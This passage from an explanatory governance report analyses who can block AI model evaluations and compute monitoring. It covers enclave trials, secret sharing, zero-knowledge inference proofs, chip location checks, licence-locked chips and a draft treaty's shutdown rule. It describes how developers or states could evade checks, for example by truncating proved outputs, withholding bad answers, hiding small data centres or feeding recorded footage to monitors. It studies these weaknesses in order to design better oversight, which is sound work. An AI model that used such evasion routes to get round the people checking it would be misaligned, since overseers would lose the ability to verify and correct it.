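The participants, all on the same call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the computation and carry it out. (Beers and Toner give a looser figure of "under two hours" for the run.) Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the other 27 minutes or so reaching an agreement, even though they had nothing to hide. Lawyers arguing over an unreleased model would presumably need much longer.

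GPT-2 fits easily on one chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model, and they call for research on this. Given that warning, Beers and Toner seem too optimistic in saying that the foundational research problems were already solved and only engineering remained.

### A unanimity rule in software

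The enclave would run only code that both AISI and Anthropic had signed, which deliberately gave each a single-party veto over every piece of code. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a portfolio page by a designer who worked on OpenMined's earlier prototypes, lists "mutual veto power" among the aims. It shows a screen on which each stakeholder votes "yay" or "nay" on a proposed computation. The screens were speculative, but the ideas behind them influenced the trial.

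This is stricter than an ordinary contract about follow-up questions. An evaluator who questions a model directly can usually ask a follow-up when an answer looks odd. In the enclave, the developer must sign new code before the evaluator can ask a follow-up that the approved code doesn't allow for. An evaluator could write code that chooses its own follow-up questions, but a developer might hesitate longer before signing it.

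The hardware does not require unanimity. Programmers could write software that runs a test when two of three reviewers approve it. But until the developer sent its weights, it could still block the test by withholding them.

Enclaves do more to limit vetoes after the run. When the parties approve the code, they also decide who will receive the results, before anyone knows what the results are. An OpenMined project with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, worked differently because the data stayed with its owner. In that project, described in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, an evaluator searched more than 200,000 training documents for mentions of three biological agents without being able to read the documents. EleutherAI approved the search code, then inspected the roughly 60 documents that the code flagged before releasing a summary to the evaluator.

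EleutherAI had one veto before the search and another after seeing the results. The evaluator could not confirm that the search had run on the promised data, a weakness that OpenMined planned to address. The evaluator also could not easily improve the search, which found 79% of the documents known to mention one soil bacterium but only 57% of those on influenza. Finding out why required looking at documents that only EleutherAI could see.

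*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes an enclave that publishes its result in a public log, together with hashes of the model, test code and test data. A developer can't keep a score it dislikes out of the log. Customers can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, provided that model also runs in an enclave.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip outside an enclave. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, and the enclave only about doubled the cost. On Nvidia's H100, which has its own enclave, the slowdown is below 5%, according to a figure cited in both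 OpenMined trials.

The threats that Schnabl and colleagues consider don't include denial-of-service attacks, which stop a system from working without breaking into it. Security researchers often exclude these attacks because cryptography can't force a machine to stay switched on. But a party with a veto can block an evaluation just by stopping the system.

### Google's model and AVERI's questions

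OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed its main goal, since neither side had real secrets to protect. The next trial, in the summer of 2026, came closer to that goal. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads. AVERI used reserve questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions.

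Joint approval is harder when the code is secret too. A developer doesn't want to show outsiders how it runs its model, but an evaluator can't safely approve code it hasn't read, because that code might copy the test questions and send them out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by breaking the code into very simple operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. Either side may hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

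The arrangement didn't fully work. Gemini depends on some of Google's own components, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Google told AVERI about the code problem. AVERI could have vetoed the arrangement at that point, but it accepted because a veto would have meant no test.

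Only the party that sets up the enclave can turn it off. Google, which was also the cloud host, could have stopped the test partway through, but it couldn't see the questions or the answers, so it would have had to decide without knowing whether the model was doing badly. A developer in that position can still block an evaluation, but it can't easily block only those with embarrassing results.

The public learned very little about Gemini. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its run, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score. The enclave kept Google from reading the questions, but it did not affect what the two organisations chose to publish.

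Most of the people who wrote *Double Blind Evals* work for Google or its partners, so its evidence is self-reported, though they are frank about the gaps. They say legal agreements and code review now slow these evaluations more than computing does. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

### The chip maker as another party

With an enclave, an evaluator and a developer don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the company that made the chip. Trask and colleagues say that breaking the protection would normally require the chip maker and the cloud host to collude. Someone who stole the chip maker's signing keys could also forge attestations.

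The chip maker can also disrupt an evaluation without seeing or stealing anything. If it withdrew a chip's certificate, or if the service that checks attestations went offline, a careful party would have to stop because it could no longer confirm which code was running. The chip maker might withdraw a certificate for a good reason, such as a newly discovered flaw. In the 2024 trial, Nvidia and Microsoft ran the checking services. Anyone can run such a service, but the parties then have to trust whoever does.

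It would be hard for a chip manufacturer to use this veto against only one evaluation, because the lowest layers of a chip's software are the same for every customer. A checking service could more easily turn away a particular user. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building confidential evaluations into AI chips themselves, which would make the chips' manufacturers even more important.

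Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in enclaves on different manufacturers' chips, so that each party can later rely on whichever attestation it trusts. If one manufacturer dropped out, the others' results would remain. But every enclave needs its own copy of the weights and questions, and a flaw in any enclave could leak both.

### Adding secret numbers together

Secure multi-party computation does not need a trusted chip. The parties exchange messages to compute a result together without revealing their own data. Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 serious incidents last year. They want to know the total, but none of them will disclose its own figure.

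The three developers agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it. For example, developer A splits 4 into 61, 85 and 58, which add up to 204, whose last two digits are 04. Each developer keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.

| | Piece A holds | Piece B holds | Piece C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
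| A's number, 4 | 61 | 85 | 58 |
| B's number, 7 | 20 | 33 | 54 |
| C's number, 2 | 90 | 47 | 65 |
| Sum, last two digits | 71 | 65 | 77 |

Each developer then announces the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums, 71, 65 and 77, add up to 213, so the total is 13. A has seen only a 20 from B and a 90 from C, and those pieces could have come from any number.

Multiplication is also possible but takes more messages. Since a language model's calculations consist largely of additions and multiplications, a developer and an evaluator could in principle run a model this way and keep both the weights and the questions secret. The method is slow in practice, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to communication between the parties. Each party needs the others to do its share of the calculation, so any one of them can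 stop the evaluation.

### Quitting with the answer

Suppose A and B announce 71 and 65, and C then withholds its sum. C can add its own 77 and learn that the total is 13. A and B cannot work out the total, because without C's sum it could be anything.

Cryptographers call the usual guarantee in this situation "security with abort". A cheating party can't learn the others' secrets or make them accept a false result, but it can prevent them from getting any result, possibly after seeing the result itself. The simple sum above has a weaker guarantee, because C could also announce a wrong number, but practical protocols add checks against that. In an evaluation, the developer could take part honestly until it saw the score, and then disconnect.

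Revealing the answer a little at a time doesn't solve the problem. In 1986 the computer scientist Richard Cleve considered two parties who want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. After every message, each party notes the result it would declare if the other disappeared. Before the first message the two notes are unrelated, so they match only half the time. After the last message they must always match. At some point in between, one party's note must predict the final result better than the other's, and that party can gain by quitting if it dislikes the predicted result.

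Cleve proved that when two parties toss a coin by exchanging r rounds of messages, a cheating party can always bias the toss by an amount on the order of 1/r. More rounds shrink the bias but can't remove it. The same is true of larger groups if half or more of the members may cheat. So no general method can guarantee in these cases that either everyone gets the result of a computation or nobody does. Researchers later found methods that give this guarantee for some simple computations, but nothing close to one for running a language model.

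By the end of the 1980s, cryptographers had shown that if more than half of the parties follow the rules and have a reliable way to broadcast messages, they can finish any computation even if the others quit. The parties split each number so that a majority of the pieces is enough to recover it. In the example above, if any two of the three sums had been enough, the other parties could have finished without C.

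This guarantee doesn't help a developer and an evaluator on their own, because a majority of two is both of them. They would need other organisations to share the computation. The guarantee also applies only after every party has handed over its data. If a party never does, the others can continue with a default value in its place. That might work for a survey of incidents, but an evaluation without the developer's weights would have nothing to test.

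### Any two of three

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret like this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. Choose a random slope, say 3, and draw the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. The three holders get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 (reduced from 11) and 3 (reduced from 14).

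Any two holders can recover the secret because two points determine a line. Between the first two holders' points, the line goes from 8 to 0 in one step, a change of −8. This equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3, and going back one step from 8 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. Between the first and third holders' points, the change is −5 over two steps. Modulo 11, −5 equals 6, and half of 6 is 3, so the slope is the same.

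One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The holder of the 8 knows that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, but there is exactly one such line for every possible secret from 0 to 10. Using a quadratic curve instead of a line would require three holders instead of two. The honest-majority method also works with these shares. If A, B and C split their numbers this way and each adds up the shares it holds, any two of the sums give the total.

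### Unlocking deposited weights

With a real model, the secret would be the key to an encrypted copy of the weights. Before release, the developer would encrypt the weights, deposit the encrypted file with a storage body, and split the key among five holders so that any three of them together could unlock the file. The holders might be the developer, a regulator, a court, a university and an evaluation organisation.

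If a dispute arose two years later, three holders could approve a test over the developer's objection. They would check an enclave's attestation and send the enclave their key shares. The enclave would rebuild the key, decrypt the weights, run the approved test and erase everything. The developer might vote against the test, but it would no longer have the only usable copy of the model.

The developer has to cooperate when it makes a deposit. It could agree to this in a contract, or a law could make the deposit a condition of selling the model. It would also need to deposit the code that runs the model, and make a new deposit for each important version. Even then, the holders couldn't use the deposit to find out how the developer trained the model or what its staff knew. Neither enclave trial involved such a deposit. In the 2026 trial, the weights entered the enclave when it started, and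 Google didn't leave a copy for later.

A dishonest developer could deposit the wrong file, and the holders might not discover this until they unlocked it. They would therefore want to check the file when it was deposited, for example by running a short test in an enclave and comparing the answers with the public product's. This test would catch a file of random numbers but might miss a slightly safer version of the model.

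The main objection is theft. Shamir's scheme doesn't require an enclave, so any three holders could secretly rebuild the key on an ordinary computer. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of being robbed or bribed, a thief would get at least three of the five shares in about 0.12% of cases. If two shares were enough, the figure would be 2.3%. Requiring all five shares would nearly eliminate this risk, but any one holder could then block the test. The risks aren't really independent, because a state that could hack one holder could probably hack several, or order those on its territory to hand over their shares.

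The thief would also need the encrypted file, so the body that stores it adds protection. For the same reason, that body has a practical veto if it holds the only copy. More copies would remove this veto but give thieves more places to look. The holders can replace shares they lose or suspect someone has stolen, but no one can take back the weights once they leak.

Depositing the most dangerous models could do more harm than a refused test. A deposit makes more sense when theft of the model would be harmful but not catastrophic, or when a court is likely to need evidence that the developer might destroy.

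### Proofs that anyone can check

A developer can also keep the model on its own machines and prove that its answers came from that model. It first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. It then attaches a cryptographic proof to each answer, showing that the answer came from those weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns only that this claim is true. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the checker compares the fingerprint with that of the model the company announced.

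Suppose a developer publishes a fingerprint in March and secretly substitutes a safer model for an evaluation in June. The safer model has different weights, so the developer can't produce valid proofs for its answers. Goyal and colleagues found this kind of cheating hard to detect from a model's answers alone.

Checking a proof is much easier than producing one, for a reason that also appears in Shamir's scheme. Two different lines cross at most once, so modulo 11 they agree at no more than one of the 11 points. Someone who claims to hold one line but has used another would fail a check at a random point at least ten times in eleven. Proof systems turn the whole computation into equations between polynomials, which are more complicated curves, over a far larger set of numbers. A false step changes the curves, and a few random checks almost certainly reveal it.

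Until recently these proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The system took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a 16-token run of GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, took 526 seconds on ordinary processors.

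*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports much better figures. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. That is 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens, but it costs only about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving a test with 1,000 such sequences would cost about $64 and take a little over a day. A company with a model of this size couldn't plausibly refuse because of the cost.

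A developer could still refuse on grounds of secrecy, because Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable also works only with whole-number arithmetic, so Solberg built a whole-number version of the model. On one standard text, its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A developer would have to offer customers the whole-number version, or the proofs would concern a slightly different model from the one they use.

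Anthropic has built a system, FlashProve, that hides the weights. Solberg describes it as proving runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100, so a batch of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each takes under four minutes. By default, each proof covers only the token that follows the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly.

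Anthropic's original fingerprint can support only a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit and fixes the weights when the developer publishes the fingerprint, but it needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters would need nearly 13 terabytes, which a large company can afford. The biggest models now have trillions of parameters, more than the model in even the largest demonstration.

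Methods that need less computation provide less assurance or less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and then opens one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4 milliseconds, but the developer has to reveal the weights along that path, and the checker doesn't see errors elsewhere.

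Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with 0.125 billion to 13 billion parameters. Proving a single 512-token challenge took 16 to 131 seconds, excluding the time to fingerprint the weights. A full training run involves many billions of tokens, so an auditor would have to rely on samples.

### Missing proofs

Only the developer can produce these proofs, because only it has the weights. Unlike with an enclave, the developer also sees every question, so it can choose which ones to answer. If an evaluator sends 1,000 questions and gets back 990 answers with valid proofs, the missing ten may be technical failures or the ten worst answers, and the proofs would not show which.

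The evaluator can partly address this by agreeing in advance that a missing proof counts as a failed question. The developer would then gain nothing by withholding a bad answer. It could still refuse the whole test, and a published fingerprint wouldn't make that refusal any more revealing.

A developer might also withhold part of an answer, so an evaluator needs to know exactly what a proof covers. Solberg points out that FlashProve will accept a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. A developer could stop the model just before it gave the dangerous part of a recipe and still prove that the rest was genuine. Sable also checks that the model stopped where its rules require, and that the developer didn't pick the random numbers that influence the reply.

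Fingerprints cover only the models a developer chooses to fingerprint. They would help the biosecurity team from the earlier example confirm that it was testing the public version of a model. But the team wanted the version without refusal training, and the developer may never have published a fingerprint for it or admitted that it exists. A rule could require fingerprints of all important versions, but someone would still have to check whether the developer had left any out.

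Once the evaluator has published a proof, anyone can check it years later without the weights or the developer's help, so the developer can't retract it or claim that someone made up the answers.

The table below shows who can block each method by technical means. A contract could add vetoes at any stage, particularly over publication.

| Method | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
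|---|---|---|---|
| Search of data that stays with its owner | The data owner or the evaluator | The data owner | The data owner, if it inspects the results first |
| Enclave with joint approval | The developer, the evaluator, the host or whoever verifies the attestation | The host | Whoever receives the results, or nobody if the enclave publishes them |
| Joint computation without an honest majority | Any party | Any party, possibly after it has seen the result | Nobody, once every party has the result |
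| Joint computation with an honest majority | Any party whose data the test needs | Half or more of the parties acting together | Nobody, once every party has the result |
| Deposited weights with a three-of-five key | The developer, until it makes the deposit; then any three key holders, the storage body, the evaluator or whoever verifies the attestation | The enclave's host | Whoever receives the results, or nobody if the enclave publishes them |
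| Proof with a published fingerprint | The developer or the evaluator | The developer, for the whole test or for single questions | The evaluator, until it publishes the proof; then nobody |

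## Which methods of monitoring chips and data centres can a state or company block?

A cryptographic proof of which model gave an answer can't show whether the developer has a hidden second data centre. States that agreed to limit AI training would have to look for hidden data centres and check what the chips in known ones were doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to do this. Satellites, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers work without the suspected state's consent, while inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need its consent. Location tracking and automatic reporting rely on features that manufacturers would build into the chips.

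Equipment of this kind needs consent only once, when someone makes the chip or installs the device. After that, the owner has to do something to stop the monitoring, such as cutting a cable, whereas a state can stop an inspection just by refusing it.

### What outsiders can see without permission

Commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, enough to reveal cooling units or equipment deliveries. Infrared cameras can pick up a data centre's heat even if the owner has disguised the building. In response, the owner could put the chips underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea.

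A state could also steal another state's power-grid data and look for unexplained demand. Electricity use gives a rough estimate of how many calculations the chips did, though Wasil and colleagues caution that the method is unproven in practice. A data centre inside a power station could hide its consumption.

Customs records might show a region importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, and banks can flag unusually large purchases. A buyer can evade both checks by using shell companies, domestically made chips or older chips, and a company can do much of this without its government's help.

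How well these methods work depends on the size of the data centre. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would depend on finding hidden chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

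Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned threshold. At the same speed per chip, 100 would need about four months and 1,000 less than 12 days. A state could therefore break the treaty's main rule in a building that foreign intelligence services might never notice.

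The draft forbids members to interfere with each other's national technical means or to deliberately conceal things from them. These means are a state's own instruments for watching another state from outside. Several US–Soviet arms treaties also banned such interference. A government willing to build a secret data centre would probably break this rule too, but other members could then object to the concealment without first proving what the chips were doing.

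### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal things satellites can't detect, such as what a model can do or why managers ignored a warning. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million after their reports that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money led to a $415 million settlement.

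MIRI's draft treaty would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that would stop whistleblowers from reporting, and treat retaliation as a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical to the most advanced work. A secret project would probably need some of these people, any of whom might disclose it.

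A state can reduce the risk of someone reporting a project by keeping the project small. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people would have an 87% chance of being reported that year, while a project of 20 would have an 18% chance. A government could also stop employees from contacting anyone abroad. Regular interviews would give employees a chance to talk, but the government would have to allow the interviews.

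Whistleblowers can also be mistaken, biased or dishonest. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that evidence from people is quick to organise but too unreliable to support an agreement on its own. Other states would want to check a whistleblower's story, but the accused state may be able to refuse the necessary inspection.

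### Equipment that needs consent once

MIRI's draft would give each state 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until someone certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't report 500 chips as broken and secretly keep using them.

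A state can leave chips off its register, so outsiders need another record to compare it with, ideally one that starts at the factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them. A country that imports all its chips can't stop these companies from recording what they sell, although the companies or their governments could refuse to share the records. The record would miss chips sold before it began, and might also miss chips from China's growing domestic industry.

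A chip could also help prove its location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a check in which servers around the world send messages to the chip and time its replies, which it signs with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its replies, but to make it seem nearer, they would have to extract the key and put it in a computer close to the server.

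Armed forces might refuse such checks because an enemy could use the chips' location to plan an attack. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect the chips in a shipping container, seal it and let the owner move it somewhere secret. Sensors inside would report any tampering. The other side might still find the container by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and seeing when the sensors registered it, so the scheme would need shielding and less precise sensors. The owner could cut the connection, but the agreement could require it to bring the container back for inspection if it did.

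Location checks don't reveal what a chip is doing, but manufacturers could add software that detects forbidden uses, such as connecting too many chips together. Nvidia has already sold graphics chips that detected when owners used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. An owner could try to modify the software, refuse to install it on older chips, or split a training run into pieces too small to trigger a report.

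Another approach is to restrict the network between chips, because with current methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within each group of chips (128, for example) and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not the code. By MIRI's figures, though, 128 H100s could reach the banned threshold on their own in about three months, so MIRI's treaty would need smaller groups or additional monitoring.

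States may object less to network devices than to new features inside chips. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a state could reasonably worry that a monitoring feature was also a back door. Harack and colleagues think network devices, which are simpler, could be ready in as little as several months of concentrated work, perhaps made in older factories that both sides could supervise. That estimate may be optimistic, since they also say that many questions remain about installing the devices on a large scale. New chip features would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

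### Inspections and interviews

Inspectors at a data centre can compare serial numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. They can also add up how long the chips ran and ask the operator to account for the time. They can test whether the records are true by rerunning a sample of the declared work on computers both sides trust. The operator might still falsify logs or hide chips before the inspectors arrive, and Wasil and colleagues point out that needing the host country's agreement can allow time for this.

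Inspectors at a chip factory can estimate its maximum output by counting the lithography machines, which print the circuits. They can also take chips from the production line and check them for required monitoring features. The owner has valuable secrets to protect, and inspectors without specialist knowledge may not recognise a violation.

Inspections of AI developers are the most similar to the evaluations in earlier sections. Inspectors can review code and safety tests, and interview staff. But software is much easier to hide than a building full of chips, and a company can move a project to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer.

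Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state may oversee them to prevent misconduct. The version of *Article IX* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the job to the treaty's own agency and doesn't mention oversight by the home state. The website's version seems better, because few researchers would accuse their government with one of its officials in the room.

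Under MIRI's draft, a member that suspects a violation could also request a challenge inspection of another member's site. The inspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved the inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, and no state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

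Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly, and that no treaty would work without these two countries. They also expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. Those services would help with large data centres but may miss small sites, where the inspection that either country can veto might be the only way to confirm a suspicion.

### Why the hardest methods to block reveal the least

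Satellites and power data mostly show that computing is happening. Training a new model and running an existing one both use electricity and produce heat, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell them apart by power use if the operator was trying to deceive the monitors. It might be possible if inspectors could first see the code briefly and learn what each kind of work looks like, but the operator would have to allow that.

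Even a perfect measurement of computing wouldn't show what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of operations instead. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability level fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a training run just below the banned threshold would produce a model that would take 27 times as many operations to train today.

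MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Such research may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so it is even harder to detect from outside. Whistleblowers are the main exception to the trade-off, because they can reveal this research or a model's abilities without the state's consent.

### A data centre that two rivals control

Harack and colleagues propose a way to learn more without letting inspectors read a state's secret code and data. Suppose state A has promised to limit its training runs and state B wants to check:

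1. Both states inspect the hardware in A's data centre and install simple devices on its network. The devices have only one purpose, so each side can examine them thoroughly.
2. As data crosses the network, the devices record cryptographic fingerprints of it.
3. A later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a second data centre that both states have inspected and continue to monitor.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints and run B's secret tests. B learns whether A kept its promise, and neither state sees the other's data.

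A variant would use secure enclaves in A's chips to produce the fingerprints. In either version, the tests could examine finished models as well as training records, so B could learn much more than from a power meter.

Many parties could halt the process. State A could disconnect the network devices or refuse to send the data, and either state could reject code that the other wants to run. Nothing would normally enter or leave the second data centre without both states' agreement, and each state might keep the right to wipe all the centre's memory if it feared a break-in. After a wipe, A would still have its original data if the states used the centre only for checking, but if A also trained models there, it could lose them.

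The country that hosts the second data centre could cut its power or seize it. Harack and colleagues favour a neutral host and suggest using several centres in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. That would protect the scheme against a host, but not against A or B.

If A refused, B could at least use the fingerprints to identify which records A had failed to produce. Harack and colleagues think a system like this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. But they say that securing such a data centre raises problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that the future of AI verification may depend on solving them.

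If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, a human assessor could examine some of the data, with A's permission, and report only yes or no. To protect its secrets, A might want the assessor to agree not to work for AI companies for several years. In an extreme case, the assessor might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most circumstances.

### Chips that stop without a licence

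Manufacturers could also make chips that work fully only with a valid licence, a signed message that lets them run for a limited time, such as 30 days. If no new licence arrived, the chips would slow down or stop. The signers of the licence could therefore slow or stop a state's chips by doing nothing, whereas a state that ignores a request for an inspection keeps its chips running.

The choice of signers therefore determines who has a veto over the use of the chips.

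| Who must sign | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The state that has the chips | That state | It can leave the agreement and keep using them |
| The monitoring state | The monitoring state | It can threaten to stop them in an unrelated dispute |
| Both states | Either one | A quarrel or a lost key is enough to stop them |
| Any three of five bodies | Any three acting together | Three can also license a violator |

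Harack and colleagues warn that if everyone has to sign, an attacker who destroyed one key could prevent all future licences. Ordinary accidents could also interrupt licensing. Suppose each of five signers independently misses 1% of monthly renewals. If all five must sign, the chips have a 45% chance of missing at least one renewal in a year. If any three are enough, the chance is about 0.01%.

A state might accept some dependence on a rival if the rival depended on it equally. Harack and colleagues compare this with nuclear deterrence, in which each side is vulnerable to the other. The comparison works best when both states have similar numbers of chips and neither can easily remove the locks on its hardware. Simple locks on racks might be easy to defeat, while locks built into the chips could be extremely difficult to remove.

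### MIRI's power-off rule

MIRI's draft goes further by making continued use of chips depend on verification. If the treaty's technical body decides that no available method gives enough assurance about a site, the owner must turn off its AI chips, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that the chips stay off. The draft also allows for features that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely.

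Under the rule, a state that blocks monitoring loses the use of its chips, whereas it could otherwise keep training in secret. Scher and colleagues also think current remote monitoring has security flaws that chip owners could exploit. They say that until the technology improves, sites would probably need to be either monitored continuously by people on site or shut down.

One objection is that compliant owners could lose their chips without anyone finding a violation. Suppose 1,000 sites are under the treaty and ten are breaking it. If the technical body can't verify eight of the violators and 3% of the compliant sites, it will shut down about 38 sites, of which about 30 are compliant. Some might run services that hospitals depend on. A grace period would help compliant sites, but two weeks would be long enough for 1,000 H100s to complete a banned training run.

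The rule also leaves other countries open to coercion. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, and both would have to agree to a remote shutdown. Under the draft, either could protect its own data centres, but a French company could lose its chips without France having a vote. Even below the ban's threshold, a training run of more than 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either side could block it.

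Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but argue that a private company in control of superhuman AI would be a greater danger. They suggest shared control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. This reasonably answers a general worry about tyranny, but does little to protect a small country that the two powers want to pressure. The draft treaty allows the council to expand, which would protect the new members, but each would also gain a veto, making the rule harder to enforce.

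Remote shutdown also makes everyone dependent on whoever holds the keys. A thief might use them to switch off a country's data centres during a crisis. Military and intelligence agencies would be especially reluctant to accept this. The draft would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but Scher and colleagues don't yet trust automated monitoring. For now, these sites would have to admit more inspectors than their owners want, accept weak checks or shut down.

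### A site with monitors but no inspectors

Suppose state A declares a site with 10,000 H100s. It lets state B's inspectors visit once to install cameras, power meters and network monitors, then refuses further visits. B still receives the data.

Each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts at full load, so the whole site would draw 14 megawatts. Over 30 days the meters show an average of 7 megawatts, enough power for half the chips to run at full load the whole time. By MIRI's figures, those chips could have done nearly 13 times as many operations as the treaty allows in one training run. Power data alone could rule out a banned run that month only if the site had averaged less than about 4% of its full load.

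The network monitors might help, because groups of chips that exchanged very little data probably didn't all work on one training run. But B can't check whether A has since added cables that bypass the monitors.

| A's claim | Can B still check it? |
|---|---|
| The site is using the amount of power A declared | Yes, while the meters work and A hasn't added another supply |
| The chips are switched off | Mostly, from the meters and from satellite images of heat |
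| All 10,000 chips are still there | Partly, from cameras and any location checks, but B can't compare serial numbers |
| Nobody has carried out a banned training run | Only if power use was very low or B trusts the network limits |
| The chips are only running an older model for customers | Not reliably |
| The model can't help someone make a biological weapon | No |
| A has no other large data centre | Not from this site's monitors; B needs satellites, trade records or whistleblowers |

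If A had installed the equipment itself and never admitted anyone, B would have much less evidence it could trust. A could have connected the meters to only half the building or sent B recorded camera footage. B could then rely only on what it could see from outside.

Even if the monitors were installed properly, the evidence would weaken over time, because meters fail and cables need replacing. After each repair, B would have only A's word that the monitors still covered everything. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could eventually order A to turn off the chips, unless the United States or China vetoed the order. B could check from outside whether A had obeyed, because 10,000 idle chips give off very little heat.

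## What happened when single states could block weapons inspections?

Governments have blocked weapons monitoring at least four times since 2017. Other governments then tried to get the same information in other ways. They did fairly well with questions they could answer from outside the country concerned, and badly with the rest.

### Russia ends an investigation in Syria

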